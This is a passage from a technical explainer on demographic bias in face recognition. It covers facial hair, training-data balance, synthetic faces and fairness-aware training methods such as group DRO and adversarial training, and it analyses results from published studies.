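| One clean-shaven, one with a sizeable beard | 0.000032 | 0.000039 |

Among African American men, two bearded strangers were 13 times as likely to be falsely matched as two strangers of whom only one had a beard. Among Caucasian men, they were 24 times as likely. In a separate test on new people, varying the match threshold with beard similarity cut the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates from 10.7 to 1.8 for African American men and from 25.9 to 1.3 for Caucasian men.

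But beards do not explain the gap between racial groups. In *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023), the ArcFace network's FMR on clean-shaven pairs was still 2.6 times as high for Black men as for white men, 3.6 times as high for Asian men and 5 times as high for Indian men.

### Similar faces or too little training

If a group has extra false matches even in good photographs, either its faces really are more alike or the network has not learned to tell them apart.

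*Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) favours the explanation that women's faces really are more alike, because they vary less in size and shape. Simple measurements don't support this. The Notre Dame and Florida teams measured 1,618 images of 583 women and 480 men. Neither splitting the images by face width nor balancing the sexes on variation in face height or on the ratio of width to height noticeably changed the scores. Subtler features could still matter.

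The evidence that training data causes the gap is stronger for race than for gender. Yucer and colleagues describe an early comparison of algorithms that Western and East Asian research groups had trained on local faces. The Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and the East Asian ones on East Asian faces. If one group's faces were harder to tell apart, both sets of algorithms should have done worse on that group. Those systems predate modern networks, and their designs may have differed in other ways. For gender, experiments found that training networks on equal numbers of men and women did not close the gap.

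A high similarity score doesn't show whether the faces are really alike or the network is failing to tell them apart, because the network itself produces the score. A fair test needs a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the network, such as three-dimensional measurements of the faces.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a test has a million non-mated pairs and a true FMR of 0.0001, which gives 100 false matches. If another 50 pairs show one person under two names, a good system will match them, and the test will count 50 more errors. The measured FMR is then about 50% too high, although only one pair in 20,000 has a wrong label. If these labeling mistakes are more common in one group, the measured FMRs will differ between groups even if the true FMRs are equal.

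For this reason, the Notre Dame and Florida teams use a version of MORPH without mislabelled images, duplicates or twins. Kurz's study uses photographs from VGGFace2, a collection gathered from the web. Bhatta and colleagues say its identity labels have known accuracy problems.

### Experiments with synthetic faces

Image generators let researchers vary one feature of a face at a time. Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025), in *GANDiff-FR*, made 10,000 images of invented people in five racial groups and changed the lighting, pose or expression. They attribute 42% of the remaining gap to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. These shares add up to 100% because the model includes only those three factors, not training data or real similarity. The paper also doesn't show how the shares were fitted, so they are best treated as a rough ranking of the three factors.

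In a larger experiment, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight recognition systems on 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. On simulated security-camera images, the false match rate for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces was two to three times the average, while the rate for European faces was close to zero. Correcting for image quality, gender, age and features such as glasses and facial hair reduced the effect of ancestry on non-mated scores (those from comparing two different people) only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. Image quality therefore seems to explain little of the gap in false matches.

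The generator accounts for some of the measured bias, though. Geradts discarded 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates of other synthetic people, against 26% of the Northern European ones, and using a second generator halved the bias. The groups hardly differed on synthetic passport photographs, whereas on real photographs from RFW the highest group FMR was 6 to 19 times the lowest. Synthetic faces are useful for finding the direction of an effect, but its size has to be measured on real faces.

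### Matching causes to remedies

| Cause | Errors it mainly affects | What could address it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training faces from a group | False matches | Add real or synthetic faces from the group, or give its faces more weight in training |
| Poor exposure or camera angle | False non-matches and failures to find the face; some false matches | Better lighting, exposure set for the face, adjustable camera height, a newer face detector |
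| Hairstyle and make-up | False non-matches | Recent reference photographs, several per person; training on partly covered faces |
| Facial hair | Both | Thresholds that depend on how similar the facial hair is; more varied training images |
| Wrong identity labels | Both, sometimes only on paper | Correct the test labels and measure again; clean the training labels and retrain |
| Real similarity within a group | False matches | Training on look-alike pairs from the group, sharper images, adjusted scores or thresholds, a second form of identification |
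| A test set that is harder for one group | Either, but only on paper | Match the test images and pairs across groups and measure again before changing the system |

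## Rebalancing the training data

If a network makes more errors on a group because it was trained on too few of that group's faces, the most direct remedy is to change the training data. Engineers can rebalance the photographs they have, collect more, or generate new ones. All three approaches have been popular, with mixed results.

### Collecting, dropping, repeating and weighting

Suppose a training set has 100,000 images, split between groups W, X, Y and Z as in the table below.

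Collecting photographs until every group has 70,000 would take 180,000 new images. This is the most expensive choice, but the only one of the four that adds information. Some vendors of gender classifiers took this route after *Gender Shades*. Dropping images until every group has 5,000 costs nothing and discards 80% of the data. Oversampling keeps everything and shows the network each image from the smaller groups several times. Weighting shows each image once, but multiplies its contribution to the training loss by:

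w_d = N ÷ (D × N_d)

Here N is the total number of images, D is the number of groups and N_d is the number of images in group d.

| Group | Images | Images left after dropping | Times shown when oversampling | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.36 | 25,000 |
| X | 15,000 | 5,000 | 4.7 | 1.67 | 25,000 |
| Y | 10,000 | 5,000 | 7 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| Z | 5,000 | 5,000 | 14 | 5 | 25,000 |

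With these weights, every group has the same total influence. An image from Z counts 14 times as much as one from W, exactly as with oversampling, so on average the two methods push the network in the same direction. But weighting is noisier, because a random batch of 256 images contains about 13 from Z, each counted five times, whereas an oversampled batch contains about 64. Linghu and colleagues build this weight into their training method for unbalanced data, but they do not report results for the weight alone.

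Neither method adds new faces. If the 5,000 images in Z show 500 people, the network still learns from 500 people, and a photograph labeled with the wrong name now has 14 times as much influence on training.

Engineers also have to decide whether to balance the number of people or the number of photographs in each group. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of adding 12,500 images to one racial group in a dataset that began with 2,500 people from each of four groups and ten images of each person. The added images were either five more of everyone already in the group or pictures of 1,250 new people. Adding images of existing people raised accuracy more in all but one combination of training and test group.

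### Adaptive resampling

All of these methods except plain collection need group labels. In 2019 Alexander Amini and colleagues proposed a way to do without them. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers called latent variables, alongside a classifier that decides whether an image contains a face. Their method estimates how common each value of each latent variable is in the training set, then picks images for training with a probability proportional to:

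1 ÷ [(Q₁ + α) × (Q₂ + α) × …]

Q₁ is the share of training faces with a similar value of the first latent variable, Q₂ the same for the second, and so on. The constant α limits how strongly the method favours rare faces. If a common face has shares of 20% and 25% and a rare one has 2% and 5%, the method picks the rare face about 30 times as often when α is 0.01, and about 6 times as often when α is 0.1.

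A face can be rare for reasons unrelated to demographics, such as an odd camera angle or heavy blur, and the method will favour those images too. Amini's method was also built for face detection, as Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues (2020) note in *Reducing Geographic Performance Differential for Face Recognition*. A detector learns what faces have in common, while a recognition network has to learn how they differ, so success in detection is only weak evidence that the method will work for recognition.

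### Equal numbers and racial gaps

The creators of FairFace and BUPT-Balancedface built them on the premise that unequal representation causes unequal accuracy. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, tested this by training the same network on 15 combinations of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface. They also trained it on MS1MV3, a collection of about 5 million images that is 76% Caucasian and under 3% Indian. These are some of their accuracies on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), in per cent:

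| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups, equal numbers | 94.85 | 94.37 | 96.97 | 95.48 | 1.13 |
| No African faces | 83.05 | 93.30 | 96.03 | 94.23 | 5.85 |
| No Caucasian faces | 93.57 | 93.92 | 92.08 | 94.72 | 1.10 |
| MS1MV3 (unbalanced, four times as large) | 96.75 | 96.42 | 99.02 | 97.32 | 1.16 |

Leaving African faces out of the training data lowered accuracy on African test subjects by almost 12 points. But training on equal numbers of faces from each group did not close the gap, since the error rate on Asian faces was still 1.9 times the rate on Caucasian faces. Leaving out Caucasian faces gave the smallest standard deviation across groups, though only by levelling down, as accuracy fell in all four.

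MS1MV3 is the awkward case. The standard deviation is nearly the same as with balanced data, and every group has fewer errors. Kolla and Savadamuthu put this down to the size of the dataset, and warn that smaller absolute differences do not make a model less biased. The error rates bear them out: with MS1MV3 the rate for Asian faces was 3.7 times the rate for Caucasian faces, about double the ratio with balanced data. Still, an Asian user would be better off with the unbalanced model, which makes about a third fewer errors on Asian faces. (All of these accuracies use a separate threshold for each group, so they are weak evidence about false matches in a deployed system.)

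Gwilliam and colleagues removed the effect of size by giving every training set 5,000 people with 18 images each. They tried 89 racial mixes. With the ArcFace loss, the accuracies on RFW included these:

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each group | 71.68 | 71.70 | 80.68 | 75.25 | 74.83 | 13.53 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.00 | 71.77 | 79.32 | 75.15 | 74.81 | 8.24 |
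| 60% African, others equal | 75.97 | 72.05 | 80.73 | 75.82 | 76.14 | 9.49 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.52 | 70.15 | 72.05 | 70.43 | 71.04 | 0.60 |

The team highlights the mix with 30% African faces, which has a smaller variance than the balanced set and almost the same mean. The variance is smaller partly because Caucasian accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The mix with 60% African faces is a better example, because it beat the balanced set in every group. The mix with the lowest variance was worse than the balanced set for all groups.

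I would not choose a training mix from these figures, however, and a careful engineer shouldn't either.

Neighbouring mixes gave erratic results: as the African share rose from 27% to 28% to 30%, the variance went from 10.4 to 12.2 to 8.2. The networks were also weak. Trained only on the Asian faces in BUPT-Balancedface, ArcFace reached 71.8% on Asian test faces for Gwilliam's team and 89.2% for Kolla and Savadamuthu. Differences in framing may explain this gap. Gwilliam's team found that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, and they describe only resizing the images, whereas Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face. Both studies still found an advantage to training on African faces. Of the four networks that Kolla and Savadamuthu trained on a single group, the one trained on African faces had the smallest standard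 deviation.

### Gender and age

The idea that each group needs its own training data is older than modern neural networks. In *Face Recognition Performance*, Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) compared six algorithms on groups defined by gender, race and age. They could train only one of the six, and training it on a single racial or age group improved its accuracy on that group. They therefore suggested keeping several algorithms and picking one to suit the person in the photograph. Training on a single group did not work for gender, as training only on women gave worse results for women than training on both sexes.

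In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) ran the most thorough test of gender balance. They trained a network 42 times, once for each combination of three losses, two datasets and seven mixes of men and women. Five of the mixes were the same size, in both people and images. The strongest combination of loss and dataset was a margin loss with MS1MV2. The table gives its true match rates (TMR), in per cent, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00001. The test sets are MORPH, which contains mugshots, and IJB-B, which contains celebrity pictures and video frames from the web.

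| Women in training data | MORPH Caucasian, men | MORPH Caucasian, women | IJB-B, men | IJB-B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | 35.37 | 19.44 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 38.23 | 24.24 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 51.74 | 27.15 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 43.38 | 22.95 |
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 38.79 | 20.39 |

Training on equal numbers of men and women still left men with a higher true match rate (TMR) on both test sets. The gap was smallest with 75% women on all four test sets in the paper, though the abstract wrongly attributes the smallest gap to a mostly male training set. But narrowing the gap barely helped women. On MORPH, moving from 50% to 75% women raised women's TMR by 0.12 points and lowered men's by 0.65. On IJB-B, the same change cut the gap from 24.6 points to 14.0 but made results worse for both sexes.

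Albiero and colleagues also removed about 1.85 million male images from MS1MV2 to match the number of female images, which they left unchanged. With the margin loss, TMR on IJB-B fell from 52.4% to 40.0% for men and from 25.7% to 22.3% for women, so training on men's faces evidently helps the model recognise women. With softmax, an older and weaker loss, the smaller balanced set gave better results for both sexes on every test set. An engineer who tested rebalancing on a weak model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a strong one.

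Albiero, Bowyer and colleagues (2020), in *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?*, fine-tuned networks on additional images of older people, and accuracy for that group fell. Training on age-balanced data did not remove the accuracy gap between age groups either.

### Balance or size

A comparison from August 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of balance and size. Linghu and colleagues trained the same 50-layer network, IResNet50, with a plain ArcFace loss, once on BUPT-Balancedface and once on the larger, unbalanced BUPT-Globalface. They tested both versions on RFW and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), using one threshold for all groups. A lower Gini coefficient means that errors are spread more evenly.

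| Test set and measure | Trained on BUPT-Balancedface | Trained on BUPT-Globalface |
|---|---|---|
| RFW, TMR | 74.09% | 78.52% |
| RFW, Gini of FNMR | 0.135 | 0.064 |
| RFW, Gini of FMR | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| BFW, TMR | 76.57% | 74.93% |
| BFW, Gini of FNMR | 0.198 | 0.135 |
| BFW, Gini of FMR | 0.440 | 0.820 |

The unbalanced training set looks better on RFW, but on BFW it produced a lower true match rate (TMR) and a far more uneven spread of false matches. It spread false non-matches more evenly in both tests.

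The two training sets differ in size as well as balance. BUPT-Globalface has over 2 million images of about 38,000 people, while BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million images of 28,000 people. Training on more people usually makes a network better for everyone, which could hide any harm from the imbalance. To isolate the effect of balance, researchers would need to also train on a subset of BUPT-Globalface with 28,000 people, 1.3 million images and the same racial proportions as the full set. Any difference in results between this subset and BUPT-Balancedface would then mostly reflect balance, and any difference between the subset and the full set would reflect size.

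The false match figures also rest on very little data. The reported Gini coefficients of FMR for RFW all differ by multiples of about 0.06, as we would expect if each came from only 11 false matches across the four groups. For instance, if the groups had 0, 1, 4 and 6 false matches, the coefficient would be 0.64. The BFW values fit a total of about 27 false matches across eight groups. The identical RFW values are therefore not evidence that the two networks are equally fair on false matches, and the jump on BFW needs to be confirmed on a larger test. The FNMR results are more reliable, since each network missed about a quarter of the mated pairs.

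Other results suggest that enlarging a dataset can help considerably even without balancing it. *DenseFace* lists results for a 100-layer network trained with the AdaFace loss on two versions of the unbalanced WebFace collection. Going from 4 million to 12 million images raised mean accuracy on RFW from 98.45% to 98.88% and cut the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.34. The nine listed models trained on BUPT-Balancedface had standard deviations between 0.49 and 0.94, but their networks and losses vary, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

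### Synthetic faces

Image generators could produce training sets that are both large and demographically balanced. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. Training a face recognition system requires many images of each synthetic person, so some pipelines combine the two. GANDiffFace, for example, creates people with a GAN, then uses a diffusion method to generate varied images of each one.

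Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, control the balance earlier in the process. They trained a model to generate embeddings for a specified race, age and gender, and a diffusion model, Arc2Face, converts each embedding into a face image. To test recognition, they generated 500,000 images of 10,000 people, with equal numbers in each category, and trained a network on them. Their fairness measure divides the FNMR of the worst-off racial group by the overall FNMR, so 1 means parity. At an overall FMR of 0.001, this ratio averaged 1.10 across five standard test sets, compared with 1.28 and 1.53 for networks trained on two other synthetic datasets, HyperFace and Vec2Face.

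The result is promising but hard to interpret. The network was larger than the one trained on Vec2Face and was trained on more images. It was also less accurate overall, which makes the gaps look smaller on this measure: if a system misses 80% of all mated pairs, no group can have a ratio above 1.25. The measure also excludes false matches, the errors that too little training data is most likely to cause.

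Earlier synthetic datasets did not close the gap. In *SDFR* (2024), a competition for networks trained on synthetic data, every final entry did best on Caucasian faces and worst on African faces in RFW. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023) reports more ethnic bias on RFW in networks trained on synthetic faces than in one trained on real faces, though the results on BFW were less clear. The FRCSyn competitions ranked entries on demographic bias by mean accuracy minus the standard deviation across groups. Higher accuracy can therefore offset a larger gap, so a mean of 96% with a standard deviation of 2 points ties with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1 point.

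A generator can only draw on the faces it learned from. SFace, another synthetic dataset, came from a generator trained on CASIA-WebFace, in which more than 80% of the people are Caucasian and fewer than 5% are Asian or Indian. Even when asked for equal numbers from each group, such a generator has learned less about the groups that were rare in its training data. Karpukhin's team saw this in their own pipeline, where near-duplicate people turned up mostly in combinations of race and age that were rare in the training data. They generated 28,000 people and kept 15,000 after removing look-alikes and flawed images. Prompting a general image generator for a balanced set of people produced fairly even labels but less varied faces, with an average distance from each face to its nearest neighbour of 0.20, compared with 0.75 for the team's own method.

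Near-duplicates are harmful because they are labelled as different people, so the network learns to separate faces that are practically the same. Identity drift is the opposite fault, where images of one invented person come to look like several people and the network learns to match different faces. If drift is worse in groups that the generator draws badly, training on its output could raise the FMR for the groups it was supposed to help.

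### Editing race or gender

Researchers can edit existing photographs instead of generating images of invented people. *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation* (Yucer, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) uses image-to-image translation to make African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian versions of each training photograph. Because every version keeps the original person's identity label, race no longer helps the network tell the training identities apart, and the network must rely on other features. However, the shape of the eyes, nose and lips varies with race and also helps to identify a person. Changing these features may therefore change the identity as well, but if they are left alone, the edit changes little more than skin colour.

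Images edited to train an attribute classifier don't need to preserve a person's identity, but they must preserve the attribute being predicted. If most people with hats in a training set are men, a classifier may learn to use masculine features as evidence of a hat. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) break such correlations in CelebA by adding pairs of GAN-generated images that differ in gender but match on the attribute being predicted.

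A GAN draws each image from a list of numbers, z. Suppose that one linear classifier predicts the hat from z, with a direction h of length 1, and another predicts gender, with a direction g of length 1 and an offset b. Moving z along g would change the gender score, but also the hat score if the two directions overlap. The edit therefore uses only the part of g at right angles to h:

z′ = z − 2 × [(g · z + b) ÷ (1 − (g · h)²)] × [g − (g · h) h]

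The new list z′ has the same hat score as z and the opposite gender score. The distance from z to z′ is twice the size of the original gender score, divided by √(1 − (g · h)²). For a gender score of 1.5, the distance is 3.0 if the two directions are perpendicular, 3.75 if g · h is 0.6, and 6.9 if it is 0.9. The more strongly two attributes are correlated in the training data, the further the edit has to move, and the greater the risk of an unrealistic face.

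*Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) describes a re-implementation of the method that used a GAN trained on CelebA. It labelled 10,000 generated images with a classifier to find the directions, then generated 160,000 images for training. Bias can still enter through the generator, which learned from the unbalanced photographs, and through the classifier that supplied the labels.

### Transforming the input image

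Retraining a recognition network is expensive, and many organisations license one that they cannot change. Kotwal and Marcel (2024), in *Demographic Fairness Transformer for Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition*, leave the network frozen and alter the photograph before it goes in. Their module, DeFT, has about 0.6 million parameters and works in three steps:

- Several small encoders, at least as many as there are demographic groups, each process the image in a different way.
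- A fusion step computes weights from the encoders' outputs and uses them to blend those outputs into one.
- A decoder turns the blend back into an ordinary three-colour image, which goes to the recognition network.

The weights for each channel of the blend add up to 1, so a face can get, say, 70% of one treatment and 30% of another. This avoids forcing people into a single racial category, and the system needs no group label when it is in use. Training does need labels, and minimises the sum of three losses:

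L = L_recognition + λ₁ L_demographic + λ₂ L_bias

The first loss rewards correct identification, and the second teaches the fusion step to pick up demographic information. For the third, let s_d be the average of one minus the cosine similarity over mated pairs in group d, and s̄ the mean of s_d over all groups. Then:

L_bias = Σ_d |s_d − s̄|

This term evens out the scores of mated pairs only. It does nothing directly about non-mated scores, whose differences cause gaps in FMR.

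In Kotwal and Marcel's illustration on RFW, DeFT raised accuracy in all four groups and cut the gap between the best and worst groups from 2.5 points to 1.2. Linghu and colleagues did not see such a gain in their own setup. With IResNet50, the Gini coefficient of FNMR improved from 0.135 to 0.113, but TMR fell from 74.1% to 72.2% and the standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0.93 to 1.04. With a 100-layer network, TMR rose by 1.2 points and the Gini coefficient of FNMR barely changed. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the network DeFT is attached to.

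### Consent

VGGFace2, MS1MV2 and most other large training sets consist of photographs from the web, and the people in them generally did not agree to their use in training face recognition systems. Karpukhin and colleagues note that some owners have withdrawn their datasets over such concerns, including the use of children's pictures. Collecting more faces from an under-represented group makes this problem worse for that group, because more of its members' photographs are used without their consent.

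Synthetic faces reduce the problem but don't remove it. The generator behind SynthFaces learned from about 50,000 embeddings of real people. The faces it generates are an average cosine distance of 0.74 from the nearest training embedding, compared with 0.43 for faces made by blending real embeddings, but a few of them could still be close copies. Karpukhin's team makes no formal guarantee of privacy. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a survey of synthetic datasets, recommends them for training but lists three areas that still need work: identity leakage, training generators only on photographs of people who consented, and generating faces without any real data.

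## Training attribute classifiers with fairness terms

An engineer with no more photographs to add can still change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, and errors on a small group barely affect that average. Fairness-aware training adds a term to the objective or restructures it, so that errors on the small group count for more or using gender or race as a cue reduces the objective less.

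### How gender becomes a cue for hair colour

Much of this research uses the same task, classifying hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) reports that only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a classifier that mislabelled every one would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

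Gender also helps predict hair colour. Suppose that 25% of women and 2% of men are blond, and the rest are dark-haired. In one photograph the hair is hard to judge, but blond people's hair looks like this ten times as often as dark-haired people's does. The odds that the person is blond are then 10 to 3 for a woman, a probability of 77%, and 10 to 49 for a man, or 17%. A classifier that minimises average error will therefore label the same hair blond on a woman and dark on a man.

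Sagawa's team trained a 50-layer network on this task in the usual way. Its average accuracy on new photographs was 94.8%, but its accuracy for blond men, the worst group, was 41.1%. On the training photographs, its accuracy was at least 99.9% for every group, so it had memorised the blond men it was shown without learning to recognise others.

### Penalising the gap

The most direct remedy is to measure the gap during training and add it to the loss. The true positive rate itself won't do, because it changes only when a face crosses the classifier's cut-off, and training needs a quantity that responds to small changes in the network. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, use the average predicted probability instead. With s̄ for the average predicted probability of blond in a group, the loss becomes:

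L = L_hair + λ × ( |s̄(blond women) − s̄(blond men)| + |s̄(dark-haired women) − s̄(dark-haired men)| )

The first difference is a soft version of the gap in true positive rates, and the second is the equivalent for false positive rates. If the four averages are 0.90, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.01, the differences are 0.40 and 0.07, so the penalty is 0.47λ.

This method needs a hair label and a gender label for every training image, but no gender label once the classifier is in use. The outcome depends mostly on λ, the weight given to the penalty. If λ is too small, the penalty has no effect. If it is too large, the easiest way to bring the penalty to zero is to give every face the same probability, and the classifier is then useless because it can't tell faces apart.

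A random batch of 128 training images contains about one blond man on average, and about a third of batches contain none, so the soft true positive rate for men is often based on a single face or cannot be computed. Sampling equally from the four groups makes the estimate more stable, but it shows the network the same 1,387 blond men repeatedly.

A small penalty doesn't guarantee a small gap in decisions. If every blond woman gets a probability of 0.70, the classifier finds all of them at a cut-off of 0.5. If 70% of blond men get 0.98 and the other 30% get 0.05, their average is also about 0.70, but the classifier misses the second group. The penalty is close to zero even though the true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points. Chuang and Mroueh add that a gap that is small on the training images may be larger on new ones. Their method also penalises changes in the average score as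 images from one group blend gradually into images from the other.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove gender from the embedding, the list of numbers from which the classifier's last layer reads hair colour. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the embedding. The main network learns to predict hair colour while making the adversary fail:

- the adversary minimises L_gender;
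- the main network minimises L_hair − λ × L_gender.

Engineers often use gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's error signal before it reaches the main network. The main network's update then raises the adversary's error instead of lowering it. Another version trains the main network to make the adversary assign every group the same probability.

Like the penalty, adversarial training requires hair colour and gender labels during training but not when the classifier is in use. The settings that matter are λ, the size of the adversary and how long it trains relative to the main network. An adversary that is too weak will fail to detect gender information that remains in the embedding. To check for this, an engineer can freeze the finished network and train a new gender classifier on its embeddings.

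In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) tested adversarial training on a simpler task, recognising objects in pictures where colour or greyscale stood in for gender. Before adversarial training, a new classifier could tell colour from greyscale from the network's features 99.0% of the time. Afterwards it still could 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Object accuracy fell from 88.5% to about 84% because the network also began to confuse different kinds of object.

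Removing all gender information from the embedding also conflicts with the task. In the illustration above, 93% of blond people are women, so even an embedding containing only the correct hair colour would carry information about gender. An adversary that predicted "woman" for blond and "man" for dark would be right 61.5% of the time. The main network can lower that to 50% only by classifying hair colour less accurately. One solution is to have the adversary predict gender only among people with the same hair colour, which matches equalized odds and does not penalize a perfect hair classifier.

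### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) leaves gender in the embedding and works on the worst group's loss. It splits the training images by hair colour and gender into four groups, and minimises the largest of the four average losses:

minimise over networks: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Switching abruptly to whichever group is currently worst makes training unstable, so Sagawa's team keep a weight q_g for each group and shift the weights gradually:

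q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss_g), then divide every weight by their sum

The network then takes a training step in which each group's loss counts in proportion to its weight. The table shows the effect with a step size η of 0.01, made-up losses and equal starting weights. The values in the last column hold if the losses stay the same for 100 updates.

| Group | Loss | Starting weight | After 1 update | After 100 updates |
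|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 2.00 | 25% | 25.35% | 67.8% |
| Blond women | 0.30 | 25% | 24.92% | 12.4% |
| Dark-haired men | 0.05 | 25% | 24.86% | 9.6% |
| Dark-haired women | 0.10 | 25% | 24.87% | 10.1% |

In real training the loss for blond men falls as their weight grows, and the weights settle.

The method breaks down when the network can memorise its training set. Every loss then approaches zero, exp(η × 0) is 1, and the weights stop moving. Group DRO becomes ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this either by penalising large network weights a thousand times more heavily than usual (a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.0001) or by stopping after a single pass through the data. These are the test accuracies on hair colour, in per cent:

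| Setting | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight decay | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| One pass | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

Group DRO and strong weight decay help only when used together. Strong weight decay with ordinary training slightly lowered accuracy for blond men, and group DRO alone did not improve it. Worst-group accuracy that is near 100% in training but far lower on new images is a warning sign of overfitting.

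It is less clear how much of the gain requires group DRO. In a wider search over settings, sampling the four groups at equal rates gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO, and both had an average accuracy of 92.9%. The reported margins of error imply that the test set has only about 180 blond men, so the two methods differ by about ten faces, which could be chance. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%, and the improvement over it is far too large to be chance.

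Group DRO depends heavily on group labels in training. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that a model with ordinary training classified 45% of blond men correctly, and that group DRO did about as badly when only some images had group labels. With labels for all images, it reached 80%. Wrong but related labels do less damage than missing ones. When Sagawa's team replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 78.9%.

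### Domain-independent training

Wang and colleagues give the network a separate output layer for each gender and share all the earlier layers. Each training image updates the shared layers and the output layer for that person's gender. Because each output layer is trained on images of only one gender, gender cannot help it distinguish blond hair from dark hair.

For a new photograph, the classifier adds up the scores from both layers and picks the hair colour with the highest total:

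prediction = the hair colour y with the largest [score(y, women's layer) + score(y, men's layer)]

Adding the two layers' scores gives a prediction without using the person's gender. In the earlier example, the ambiguous hair is ten times as likely on a blond person as on a dark-haired one. If the scores behave like log-odds, the women's layer gives ln(10/3) = 1.20 in favour of blond and the men's layer gives ln(10/49) = −1.59. The total is −0.39, so the classifier labels the hair dark for both men and women. With ordinary training, the classifier labelled a woman blond when the evidence was stronger than 3 to 1, but the threshold for a man was 49 to 1. Adding the scores sets the threshold at about 12 to 1 for both, so the classifier finds more blond men and misses more blond women.

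Using only the layer for the person's own gender would again hold men and women to different standards, and Wang's results show the drawback. The team trained a network on 39 CelebA attributes and evaluated it on the 34 with enough examples. They measured average precision, which is high when faces with an attribute score above faces without it, and weighted it so that men and women with the attribute counted equally.

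| Method | Weighted average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7% |
| Adversarial training | 71.9% |
| Separate layers, own gender's layer only | 73.8% |
| Separate layers, scores added | 76.3% |
| Oversampling | 77.6% |

Plain oversampling outperformed every other method on CelebA. Wang's team expected this because the dataset is large and its imbalance is moderate: on average, about 80% of the people with a given attribute are of one gender. On their object task, where the imbalance was 95% to 5%, oversampling reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for domain-independent training.

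Separate layers helped on every CelebA attribute with more than 80% of its examples in one gender, but they sometimes did harm on more balanced attributes because each layer learns from only part of the data. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that bias mitigation methods in general become much less effective when training images are few.

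### Fair supervised contrastive loss

Contrastive training shapes the embedding before a classifier is trained. It takes each image in turn as the anchor, pulls images with the same label closer to it and pushes other images away. In *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) show why this rewards the network for learning gender. When the anchor is a blond woman, nearly all the other blond people are women, while more than half of the dark-haired people in the illustration above are men. An embedding that separates women from men therefore partly separates blond people from dark-haired people.

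Their fair supervised contrastive loss (FSCL) changes which images it pushes away. For an anchor with embedding z, it is:

loss = −(1 ÷ |P|) × Σ_{p in P} log [ exp(z · z_p ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_{n in N} exp(z · z_n ÷ τ) ]

P is the set of images with the anchor's hair colour, of either gender. N contains only images with the other hair colour and the same gender as the anchor. For a blond woman, the loss pulls blond women and blond men closer and pushes dark-haired women away. Encoding gender no longer lowers the loss, and it raises the loss when the image to be pulled closer is of a blond man. A second version, FSCL+, also averages the loss within each group so that large groups don't dominate.

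After this stage, engineers freeze the network and train a small classifier on the embeddings. The temperature τ, which Park's team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The makeup of each batch also matters, because the loss can't pull an image of a blond woman towards images of blond men if the batch contains none.

Park's team's CelebA results include the three attributes below, with faces grouped by gender. The team didn't test hair colour. The equalized-odds gap here is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, in percentage points, and accuracy is in per cent.

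| Method | Attractive: gap / accuracy | Big nose: gap / accuracy | Bags under eyes: gap / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.8 / 79.6 | 17.6 / 84.0 | 15.0 / 83.9 |
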